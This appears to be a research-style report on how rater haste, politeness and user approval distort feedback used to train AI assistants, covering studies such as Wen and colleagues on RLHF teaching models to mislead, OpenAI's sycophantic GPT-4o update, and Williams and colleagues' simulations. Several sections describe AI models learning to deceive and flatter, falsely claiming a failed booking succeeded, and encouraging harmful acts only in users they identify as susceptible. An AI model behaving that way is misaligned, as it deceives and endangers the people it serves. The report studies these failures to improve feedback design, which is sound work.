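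Agreement between raters is good evidence of accuracy only if their errors are independent. If hurried raters all trust the more confident answer, they will agree even when it is wrong. Agreement rates can therefore miss shared errors, though they do reveal random ones. Checks based on agreement may also encourage shared errors, since a rater who could lose work for being an outlier has a reason to guess what the others will choose.

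### Working conditions at Google's contractors

The best-documented instructions to hurry come from Google's internal 2023 guidelines for contractors who rated Bard (now Gemini), which Bloomberg reported on. Google told workers to judge some answers from what they already knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In one training example, workers had to assess Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

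Evidence about more recent deadlines comes from interviews with ten people who trained Google's AI, which the *Guardian* reported in September 2025. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the account of a woman who worked for the Hitachi-owned contractor GlobalLogic. About six months into the job, her time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. According to Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, described dozens of tasks a day at about ten minutes each and said the work had given her panic attacks. Her job included moderating violent and sexual content, so the panic attacks can't be attributed to deadlines alone.

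According to Slashdot's summary of the *Guardian* report, a worker at another contractor, Appen, had already written to the US Congress in May 2023 to complain about the pace of work.

GlobalLogic workers also published a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay and job security, according to The Nation (2025). The company declined to comment to the magazine. In HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), more than 200 contractors say they lost their jobs without warning that August. Workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests.

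That motive remains an allegation. The claims of short deadlines are more credible, because workers at different contractors described similar pressure over more than two years. But people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, and the reports contain no measurements of how a shorter time limit changed the ratings.

### Why hurry rewards answers that look right

Hurried raters may judge an answer by what they can see quickly, such as its tone, layout and apparent detail, rather than choose at random.

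Suppose a rater has time to check a share c of answers, and a check always reveals whether an answer is correct. They approve unchecked answers that look right and reject any that look wrong. Among answers that look right, they approve all the correct ones and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones. They reject every wrong answer that also looks wrong. So:

gain in approval from being right, for an answer that looks right = c

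gain in approval from looking right, for a wrong answer = 1 − c

Suppose raters approve the answers they check if they are right, and the rest if they look right. If they check 60 per cent of answers, being right raises an answer's chance of approval by 60 percentage points and looking right raises it by 40. If a deadline reduces checking to 20 per cent, those figures become 20 and 80. This is response-dependent bias, because the deadline raises approval of polished wrong answers but not of clumsy ones. If sounding correct is easier for a model to learn than being correct, training on these ratings will then teach it to sound correct.

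In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot for people with limited time. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so a person reading at normal speed could get through only about a fifth of the text. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

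The team trained the passage model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged arguments about such passages without a time limit, and the other from votes on the comparison site Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the team based the reward on how the students tested programs. In a pilot study, students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

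| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models more, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. In one version of the passage task, participants did worse than chance. Participants didn't try less hard when judging the trained models. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

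The trained models had become better at passing a quick check. They backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. When the team trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often.

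Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit for each task, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors more time would have prevented. How they trained the models is a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the prompts, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

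The critics then repeated the passage experiment with the Arena-based reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passage as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

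Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they said training software often cuts text short.

In the simple model above, a rater who never sees the passage has a c of 0. A correct answer then gets no extra reward, so the result is about what we would expect. Real raters with 15 minutes and a search engine check at least some claims. The human study is still good evidence that people in a hurry can miss errors in polished answers, but the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. Even the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

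### One opinion or three

Hurried raters make mistakes, so a company might pay several people to judge each pair of responses and keep only the labels they agree on. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper about Meta's AI characters for social chat, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves a reward model. Raters chose the more engaging of two responses.

Three people independently judged each pair in a sample from real conversations. The team then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs with unanimous votes, all the votes including contradictory ones, or one randomly chosen vote per pair. It tested each model on separate pairs, once against a random vote and once against unanimous votes. These are the results for the models that score one response at a time:

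| Training data | Matched a random vote | Matched unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All votes | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Single votes trained the reward model about as well as unanimous ones, as we would expect if most errors were random. But when the model was tested against single votes, training seemed to have almost no effect. Models given both responses together showed a similar pattern, though they improved by one or two points even on the random votes.

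A rough calculation shows why the improvement was hard to see. If the original model did no better than chance on pairs that split the raters, its two scores imply that raters were unanimous on a little over half of all pairs. A four-point improvement on the unanimous pairs would then raise the score on the mixed set by only about two points. With 2,500 test pairs, the standard error is about one point, so sampling error could easily hide the gain.

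For this kind of data, a company could therefore collect one opinion on each of many training pairs and save the repeated judgements for testing. Nie and colleagues limit the finding to engagement, which is subjective, and say that tasks that need factual precision may require stricter agreement.

Requiring raters to agree won't necessarily help if they are in a hurry, though. Suppose three raters each independently check 20 per cent of answers, and all see a wrong answer that looks right. A single rater approves it 80 per cent of the time. All three approve it 51 per cent of the time and all three reject it 0.8 per cent of the time, so keeping only unanimous verdicts raises the share that are wrong from 80 to 98 per cent. If each rater checks 60 per cent of answers, keeping only unanimous verdicts lowers that share from 40 to 23 per cent. Requiring agreement improves the labels only when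 raters have time to check most answers.

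## What happened when models were trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. It withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT users have no deadline for giving these ratings and can ignore the buttons altogether, which suggests that pressure isn't the only problem with training on approval.

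### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had often found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in ChatGPT to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

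In OpenAI's early assessment, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial individually but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that each pass their own tests can still add up to a failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 with one change and by 0.2 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training makes flattery more common.

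OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

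According to four OpenAI employees cited in a New York Times report (reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*), test users preferred the responses of a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Both users' stated preferences and their behavior therefore favored HH.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. The Decoder, summarising the same report, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some testers worried about the model's tone and style. In both accounts, good results from users outweighed the doubts of people whose job was to look for problems.

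Users were free not to rate responses, so removing pressure from a feedback prompt isn't enough to make the feedback safe to train on. There are at least two possible reasons. Users may sincerely enjoy agreement, in which case their ratings were accurate. Or agreeable answers may have discouraged dissatisfied users from pressing thumbs-down, as in the earlier example of the apologetic assistant. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell from this case which explanation applies or how much the reward contributed.

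OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may like being told that their business plan is brilliant and regret it a month later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

### Why Meta used predicted thumbs only for ranking

Meta's work on AI characters for social chat describes in more detail what can go wrong. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how a user would react to a character's message, such as whether they would give it a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They compared these predictions with the scores from their main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices between responses.

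Nie and colleagues concluded that the predicted thumbs-up was unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning, because it contained biases that training could exploit. It had agreed well with the main reward model in a small study. The two also gave similar results when Meta compared versions of the chat model, with scores trending upwards from version 7 to version 12.

One bias comes from users reacting late. If someone asks a character to help plan a party, the character may first ask how many guests are coming and then suggest a plan. Users tend to press a thumbs button after the plan but not after the question. The predictor trained on these reactions therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions, even when a question is what the user needs.

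Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on the predictions could be rewarded for pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

The share of reactions that are positive also varies with what people use the characters for, such as romantic role-play or making images. Suppose 90 per cent of reactions to role-play messages are positive, and 60 per cent of reactions to images. A predictor that gave every role-play message a 0.9 chance of a positive reaction and every image a 0.6 chance would match the average for each use, but it couldn't tell a good response from a bad one.

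Finally, the predictions depended too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A user who is already enjoying a story may seem likely to approve of the next message whatever it contains.

The bias toward long answers and pleasantries depends on the response, so it can make a worse candidate response score higher than a better one. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood also affect approval, but they are the same for every candidate reply to a given message, so their effects should largely cancel when training compares those replies. They still do harm if the predictor learns to recognise moods and topics instead of quality. All these biases can arise without pressure, because they come from when people choose to react and what they are doing at the time.

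Meta still used predictions of a thumbs-up and of continued conversation as additional scores when ranking responses for the training set. Existing models wrote several responses to each message, a reward model scored them, and the best one was added to the set if its score was high enough. A biased score can do less harm in ranking than in reinforcement learning, because ranking only chooses among responses that existing models have already written, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score.

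The failure of version 12 was another reason for Meta's caution, though thumbs data didn't cause the failure. A reward model trained on preferences about real users' conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for typical successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, scored it higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9 per cent, and a measure of how many people engaged at all hardly changed.

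Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model, meaning that training had pushed the chat model towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. This can also happen when annotators choose carefully. Meta afterwards treated a score above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Meta published no results from a model trained directly on predicted thumbs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, shows what direct training can do, though with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The team then used a training method called KTO to make responses like the highly rated ones more likely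 and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated this cycle several times.

In one scenario, the user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it discouraged the user from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

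In another scenario, users described something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them. Because many real users would prefer honest advice, Williams and colleagues ran the scenario again with only a small share of users who rewarded encouragement. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

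Averages make this kind of behaviour hard to notice. Suppose the 2 per cent approve of sound advice 40 per cent of the time and of encouragement 90 per cent, while everyone else approves of sound advice 80 per cent of the time and of encouragement 10 per cent.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2 per cent | 80.2% |

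Training that raises approval will favour the last row, but the company would see an improvement of only one percentage point. Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either, as the trained models often scored about the same as before on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the difference disappeared.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training set did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking scenario, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect. When the team let a trained model reason in private before it replied, it almost always used that reasoning to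 justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find a small group of users whose approval is easy to win. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real product, because Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble and designed the users' reactions. They cite Wen and colleagues' human study in support, but Carroll later helped find serious faults in how that study's models were trained.

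If a model can recognise politeness from how people write, it could exploit politeness in the same way. It might use emotional appeals on polite users who find it hard to press thumbs-down and give blunt users plain answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What people approve of without being pushed

The researchers chose the simulated users' preferences. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked real people to rate four assistants that differed in how much they agreed with the user. All four were GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. One put accuracy above agreement but remained respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions.

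The researchers first tested the assistants on questions with known answers. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one assistant about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, and rated the conversations on a five-point scale.

| Assistant | General knowledge | Correct after pushback | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first assistant |
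|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The instructions had little effect on the assistants' knowledge but a large effect on whether they stuck to a correct answer. People were least satisfied with the assistant that stuck to correct answers most reliably. They also found it less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the assistant without special instructions.

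Approval didn't keep rising with sycophancy, as ratings of the two sycophantic assistants weren't significantly different from those of the ordinary one. Training on such ratings might therefore push a frank model towards ordinary agreeableness without going all the way to flattery. But the ratings barely reflected how unreliable the strongly sycophantic assistant was, so an ordinary model that became more like it might lose most of its accuracy under pushback without losing any approval.

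These people rated discussions about policy, which often had no correct answer, and the accuracy scores came from separate tests, so they weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. The accuracy-first assistant may also have sounded colder. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. If tone was the cause, a warmer assistant that disagreed just as often might have done better.

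People gave their ratings in a survey, not to the assistant, so reluctance to criticise it directly probably explains little of the gap. Participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one, which suggests that being challenged was uncomfortable. Becoming less confident can be a good outcome, but people may not rate the assistant more highly for it.

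In a second study, 198 other people got feedback on emails they had written, and the agreeable assistants did no visible harm. Another AI model rated the quality of the final emails about the same whichever assistant had helped.

### What written corrections add

Besides approving of responses, users write things like "that's the wrong year" or "I asked for a table", usually without being asked for feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that such reactions were much more common than thumbs among 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers pressed a thumb on 0.6 per cent of turns, while software detected positive or negative sentiment, most of it negative, in about 8 per cent.

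A correction also contains more information than a thumb. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much more. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and used an AI model to plant errors in them, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Another model then tried to improve each answer, sometimes with a simulated user's comment and sometimes without one. These are the results for the larger of two models:

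| What the user's comment contained | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% |

The bare complaint in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down, and it produced only about a third of the improvement that a full correction did. The smaller model needed more help. It fixed fewer than half of the errors by itself and about four fifths with full corrections, and a bare complaint again produced about a third of the improvement.

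Comments from real conversations helped too. The larger model dealt with 70 per cent of users' complaints when it couldn't read them and 89 per cent when it could. The smaller model went from 26 to 53 per cent. These figures are less certain because another AI model judged whether each new answer had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations, though strongly on the planted errors.

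Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often overlook the value of corrections. They selected planted errors that the larger model had fixed only when it saw the comment, then asked an AI judge to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. The judge chose the corrected answer only 55 per cent of the time. Judges were worse at spotting errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix alone, and they gave too much weight to style. A company that replaced its users with AI judges could therefore lose the information it most needed from them.

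In the experiment, the models only revised their answers on the spot and were not trained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but existing training experiments have had more mixed results.

### Mixed results from training on reactions

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on users' reactions in large collections of real chats. One method used only whether users had praised or criticised an answer. The other had a stronger model write new versions of the criticised answers and trained on those. They tried this second method both with and without giving the stronger model the user's complaint.

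The team tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both. The table gives the scores for one of the two chat collections.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
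| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on praise and criticism alone clearly helped Mistral but barely changed Vicuna. With the other chat collection, Vicuna's WildBench score fell to 21.3. Showing the complaint to the stronger model improved results on the short questions and worsened them on the complex ones. Much of the gain in the bottom two rows probably comes from copying a stronger model, so the difference between those rows is the fair test of whether the complaints helped.

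Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said. This could help with short, vague requests but hurt with WildBench's detailed instructions. The grading may also have affected the results, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame automated judges for the earlier study's finding that complaints often add little. But they didn't repeat the training, so we don't know whether human graders would have reversed the WildBench result.

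The messages users sent just before an answer they praised were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen messages. When Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. This praise was voluntary, but training on it would reward the model for ignoring its safety rules.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) is more encouraging about informal comments. It trained a model to link its answers with written comments on them, then to produce the kind of answers that get favourable comments. Comments in the loose, subjective style of ordinary users raised the average maths score by 5.8 points, only 2.5 points less than comments in the style of a professional reviewer. But these comments only imitated the way users write, so the experiment didn't test how often real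 users are mistaken or polite.

### When a model learns from thanks

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a very small model on data influenced by politeness. The model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A simulated user reacted in words to each attempt, and each night the model trained on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. Kongsilp varied how the system identified successful attempts and repeated most versions five times.

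When the system had access to the true outcome, the model's score on new tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts instead, its score rose to about 55 in the first week but fell to 27 by the end of the second.

In other versions, a separate program read the user's reactions. Users sometimes responded politely to failures, with remarks like "thank you so much for trying", before leaving without a purchase. One version of the program counted some of these reactions as approval. In three of the five runs with that version, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Its score fell to 3 or less and never recovered, and it had mostly stopped buying anything.

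Kongsilp then changed the program so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On reactions recorded earlier, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that it misclassified as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs that used the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite farewell.

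A few misread reactions can do so much damage because the model fails most of the time at first. Suppose it succeeds in 150 of 1,000 attempts, and the program accepts a tenth of the successes and a fiftieth of the failures. The model then trains on 15 successes and 17 failures, even though the program is five times as likely to accept a success as a failure. Once the model succeeds in 600 of 1,000 attempts, it trains on 60 successes and 8 failures with the same program.

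The first-night results fit this explanation. Of the 20 runs in which a program read the reactions, seven trained on a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Twelve of the other thirteen ended at 28 or more, and the remaining run never trained on anything. Kongsilp also reports a strong correlation between the share of failures in the training data and the final score, but this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to train on.

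The stricter program accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the system knew the true outcome. By day 60, the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they had learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Runs with even fewer accepted attempts had held their gains for two weeks, so the small number of attempts may not fully explain the decline.

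In a second setting, the model handled customer service for airlines and shops. The simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked the model for a task it had got wrong. The program correctly identified their thanks, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. After a somewhat larger model was trained on the accepted conversations, the share of test tasks it completed fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent. Bad feedback doesn't explain the whole drop, since the same model fell to 13 per cent when it was trained only on true successes.

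Kongsilp designed the polite shoppers. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. They trained on a handful of examples a night, so each mistake affected them much more than it would have among millions of ratings.

### The missing experiment

We found no experiment that varies the pressure in a feedback prompt and then trains models on the answers. Kongsilp's experiment comes close in one respect, because he replaced plain-spoken users with polite ones and the results got worse. But he also changed the program that read their reactions, and nobody asked the users for a rating.

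*Feedback by Design* (2026) compared the feedback that 20 human participants gave to two systems. Each participant did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a version with tools that make feedback easier to give. The study varied how much help participants had in giving feedback, but it did not vary the consequences they faced for declining or criticising.

A company could run the missing experiment by adding training to the randomised test of prompts described earlier. It would train one reward model on votes from a prompt that users can easily dismiss and another on votes from a prompt that blocks the conversation, then use each to train a copy of the same assistant. Detecting a difference in the votes would take relatively little data. If the blocking prompt raised the share of votes for the warmer of two answers from 50 to 53 per cent, about 2,200 votes under each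 prompt would put the difference two standard errors from zero.

Judging the trained assistants would be harder. If the company again used both prompts to collect ratings, the assistant trained under pressure might win because it had learned what people approve of under pressure. The company would need to test the assistants on questions with known answers, or get careful opinions from people who felt free to decline and to criticise.

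## Collecting and weighting feedback that can be trusted

A company can judge trained assistants using careful opinions from people who feel free to decline and to criticise. It can also use a few hundred of these opinions to check, and partly correct, the much larger number of cheap ratings it collects anyway. To get these careful opinions, it needs a prompt that makes any honest response easy to give.

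### Removing one error at a time

Nobody seems to have tested the following changes one by one in a chat product. Their predicted benefits are based mostly on evidence from surveys, marketplaces and course evaluations.

If users can decline a feedback request with one press of a visible button, and the request doesn't come back, they stop giving answers just to get rid of it. The company then gets fewer answers, though the drop can be small, as it was at Minnesota's medical school. The approval rate can still be too high if dissatisfied users decline more often than satisfied ones.

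In a side-by-side comparison, separate "same" and "neither" buttons would remove the arbitrary choices described earlier and show when both answers are bad. They would also leave fewer usable votes, since some people will press "same" to avoid reading.

Asking a random sample of users for feedback collects far fewer labels but reduces the bias from who responds. It works better if the moment of asking is random too. Random timing reduces the errors that come from when people choose to give feedback, such as those caused by farewells in Meta's predictor of thumbs, but it will sometimes interrupt a task. The company also has to decide whether to sample users or sessions. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 users have 50 sessions a month each and the other 900 have one. The 100 heavy users account for 85 per cent of sessions. If 80 per cent of them are satisfied but only 50 per cent of the others are,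 a random sample of sessions will show about 75 per cent satisfaction and a random sample of users about 53 per cent.

Ignoring presses during the first second after a prompt appears would remove accidental answers, such as a tap meant for the text underneath. A delay that short would barely inconvenience people, but a long one would be a burden. A one-second delay would not have fully fixed Claude Code's survey, because someone who thought for ten seconds before typing "2" as a reply would still have recorded a rating. A key that people never use for replies would have been safer. An undo link can help people correct some of the remaining mistakes. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with an "Unsend" link that stayed for six seconds. Most participants thought that was long enough, though many hadn't noticed the link.

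To make ratings less polite, someone other than the assistant should ask for them, and the answers should be private. A plain page outside the chat could do this if the company promises that the assistant won't see individual ratings. People also need to believe that a low rating does no harm, as the experience of the freelancing site and Airbnb suggests. A separate page will probably get fewer responses, and people may remember less of the conversation. The gain may also be small, since the evidence that people are polite to machines is weak.

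### Asking again once the outcome is known

These changes help people report what they think, but what they think can be wrong. A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice until the television arrives without the promised feature.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played both the shopper and the judge. In one version, the judge compared two conversations as soon as the shopper had decided what to buy. In the other, it first saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

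When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. In one example, this chatbot told a shopper who required 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the products had it.

The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after the buyers learned whether their product met the requirements. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

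| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, with more expensive suitable products in between. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have thought the chatbots were equally good, but their second ratings differed by more than a point.

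This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal when people can't check what the assistant tells them. It is weaker evidence about training on real users' delayed ratings, because a language model supplied the training feedback. The participants also shopped for products using requirements the researchers gave them, and the outcome was a simple fact about the product.

Outside a simulation, the company has to wait for the outcome, and by then some users will have forgotten the conversation or will ignore the request for feedback. Others may blame the assistant for bad luck. Some outcomes arrive quickly, though. A coding tool could ask for feedback after the user has run the program, and a booking assistant after the airline has confirmed the ticket. That would have helped the simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment, who couldn't see the database and so thanked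 the model for tasks it had got wrong.

A delay won't necessarily remove politeness. Someone who finds it awkward to criticise the assistant today may find it just as awkward next week, so the later question should also appear on a neutral page.

### Randomising the pressure

A company can measure how much its current prompt distorts answers by extending the randomised test described earlier to two kinds of pressure at once. A simple design has four groups, which differ in whether the assistant or a neutral screen asks for the rating and whether the prompt has a skip button. The table gives invented results for 1,000 users in each group.

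| Who asks | Skip button | Approve | Disapprove | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral screen | Yes | 420 | 280 | 300 |
| Neutral screen | No | 570 | 430 | – |
| Assistant | Yes | 450 | 210 | 340 |
| Assistant | No | 690 | 310 | – |

On the neutral screen, removing the skip button adds 150 approvals and 150 disapprovals. The even split suggests that many of these people pressed at random, because about 180 of them would have approved if they had been as satisfied as those who answered freely. When the assistant asks, removing the button adds 240 approvals and 100 disapprovals.

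Random assignment makes the four groups' opinions of the earlier answers similar, so the remaining differences come from the prompt. The assistant gets 30 more approvals per 1,000 than the neutral screen when there is a skip button, and 120 more when there isn't. Most of the extra approval therefore appears only when people can't skip. A difference of 120 would be obvious with groups of this size, but the company would need about 2,200 people per group for a difference of 30 to be two standard errors from zero.

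The company should count answers per 1,000 people who saw the prompt. The approval rate among those who answered mixes two effects, because a skip button changes both who answers and what they say.

Response times help identify random presses. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read, so someone who chooses after four seconds can't have read both. If removing the skip button mostly adds very quick presses, people are probably pressing only to dismiss the prompt. A single quick press proves little, though, because a user whose files have just disappeared can sincerely disapprove right away.

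The company can also check approvals against what users do later. Suppose half of satisfied users copy the answer into a document, but only a tenth of dissatisfied users do. If every approval is sincere, 50 per cent of the people who approve will copy the answer. If a prompt collects 760 approvals and 160 of them are insincere ones from dissatisfied users, only about 42 per cent will. The company could use that drop to estimate that 79 per cent of the approvals are sincere.

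This works only if copying is a consistent sign of satisfaction, and often it isn't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in an open-ended conversation, however much they like it. People also copy by mistake, or copy a wrong answer because they believe it. Returning to the product is no safer a sign of quality, since ChatGPT's test users were more likely to come back to the version whose tone worried OpenAI's staff. A prompt that annoys people may also change what they do next, even if it doesn't change their opinion of the answer.

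More detailed behavioural data has similar limits. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a 2026 study, found that data on mouse movements made reward models much better at predicting people's preferences. But the preferences were choices workers had recorded, so a model that predicts them well can also reproduce the errors in them.

### Correcting an average

Once a company has estimated how often people give the wrong answer, it can correct its approval rate. As before, α and β are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who approve. Solving the earlier equation for the share of satisfied users gives:

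estimated share satisfied = (recorded approval − β)/(α − β)

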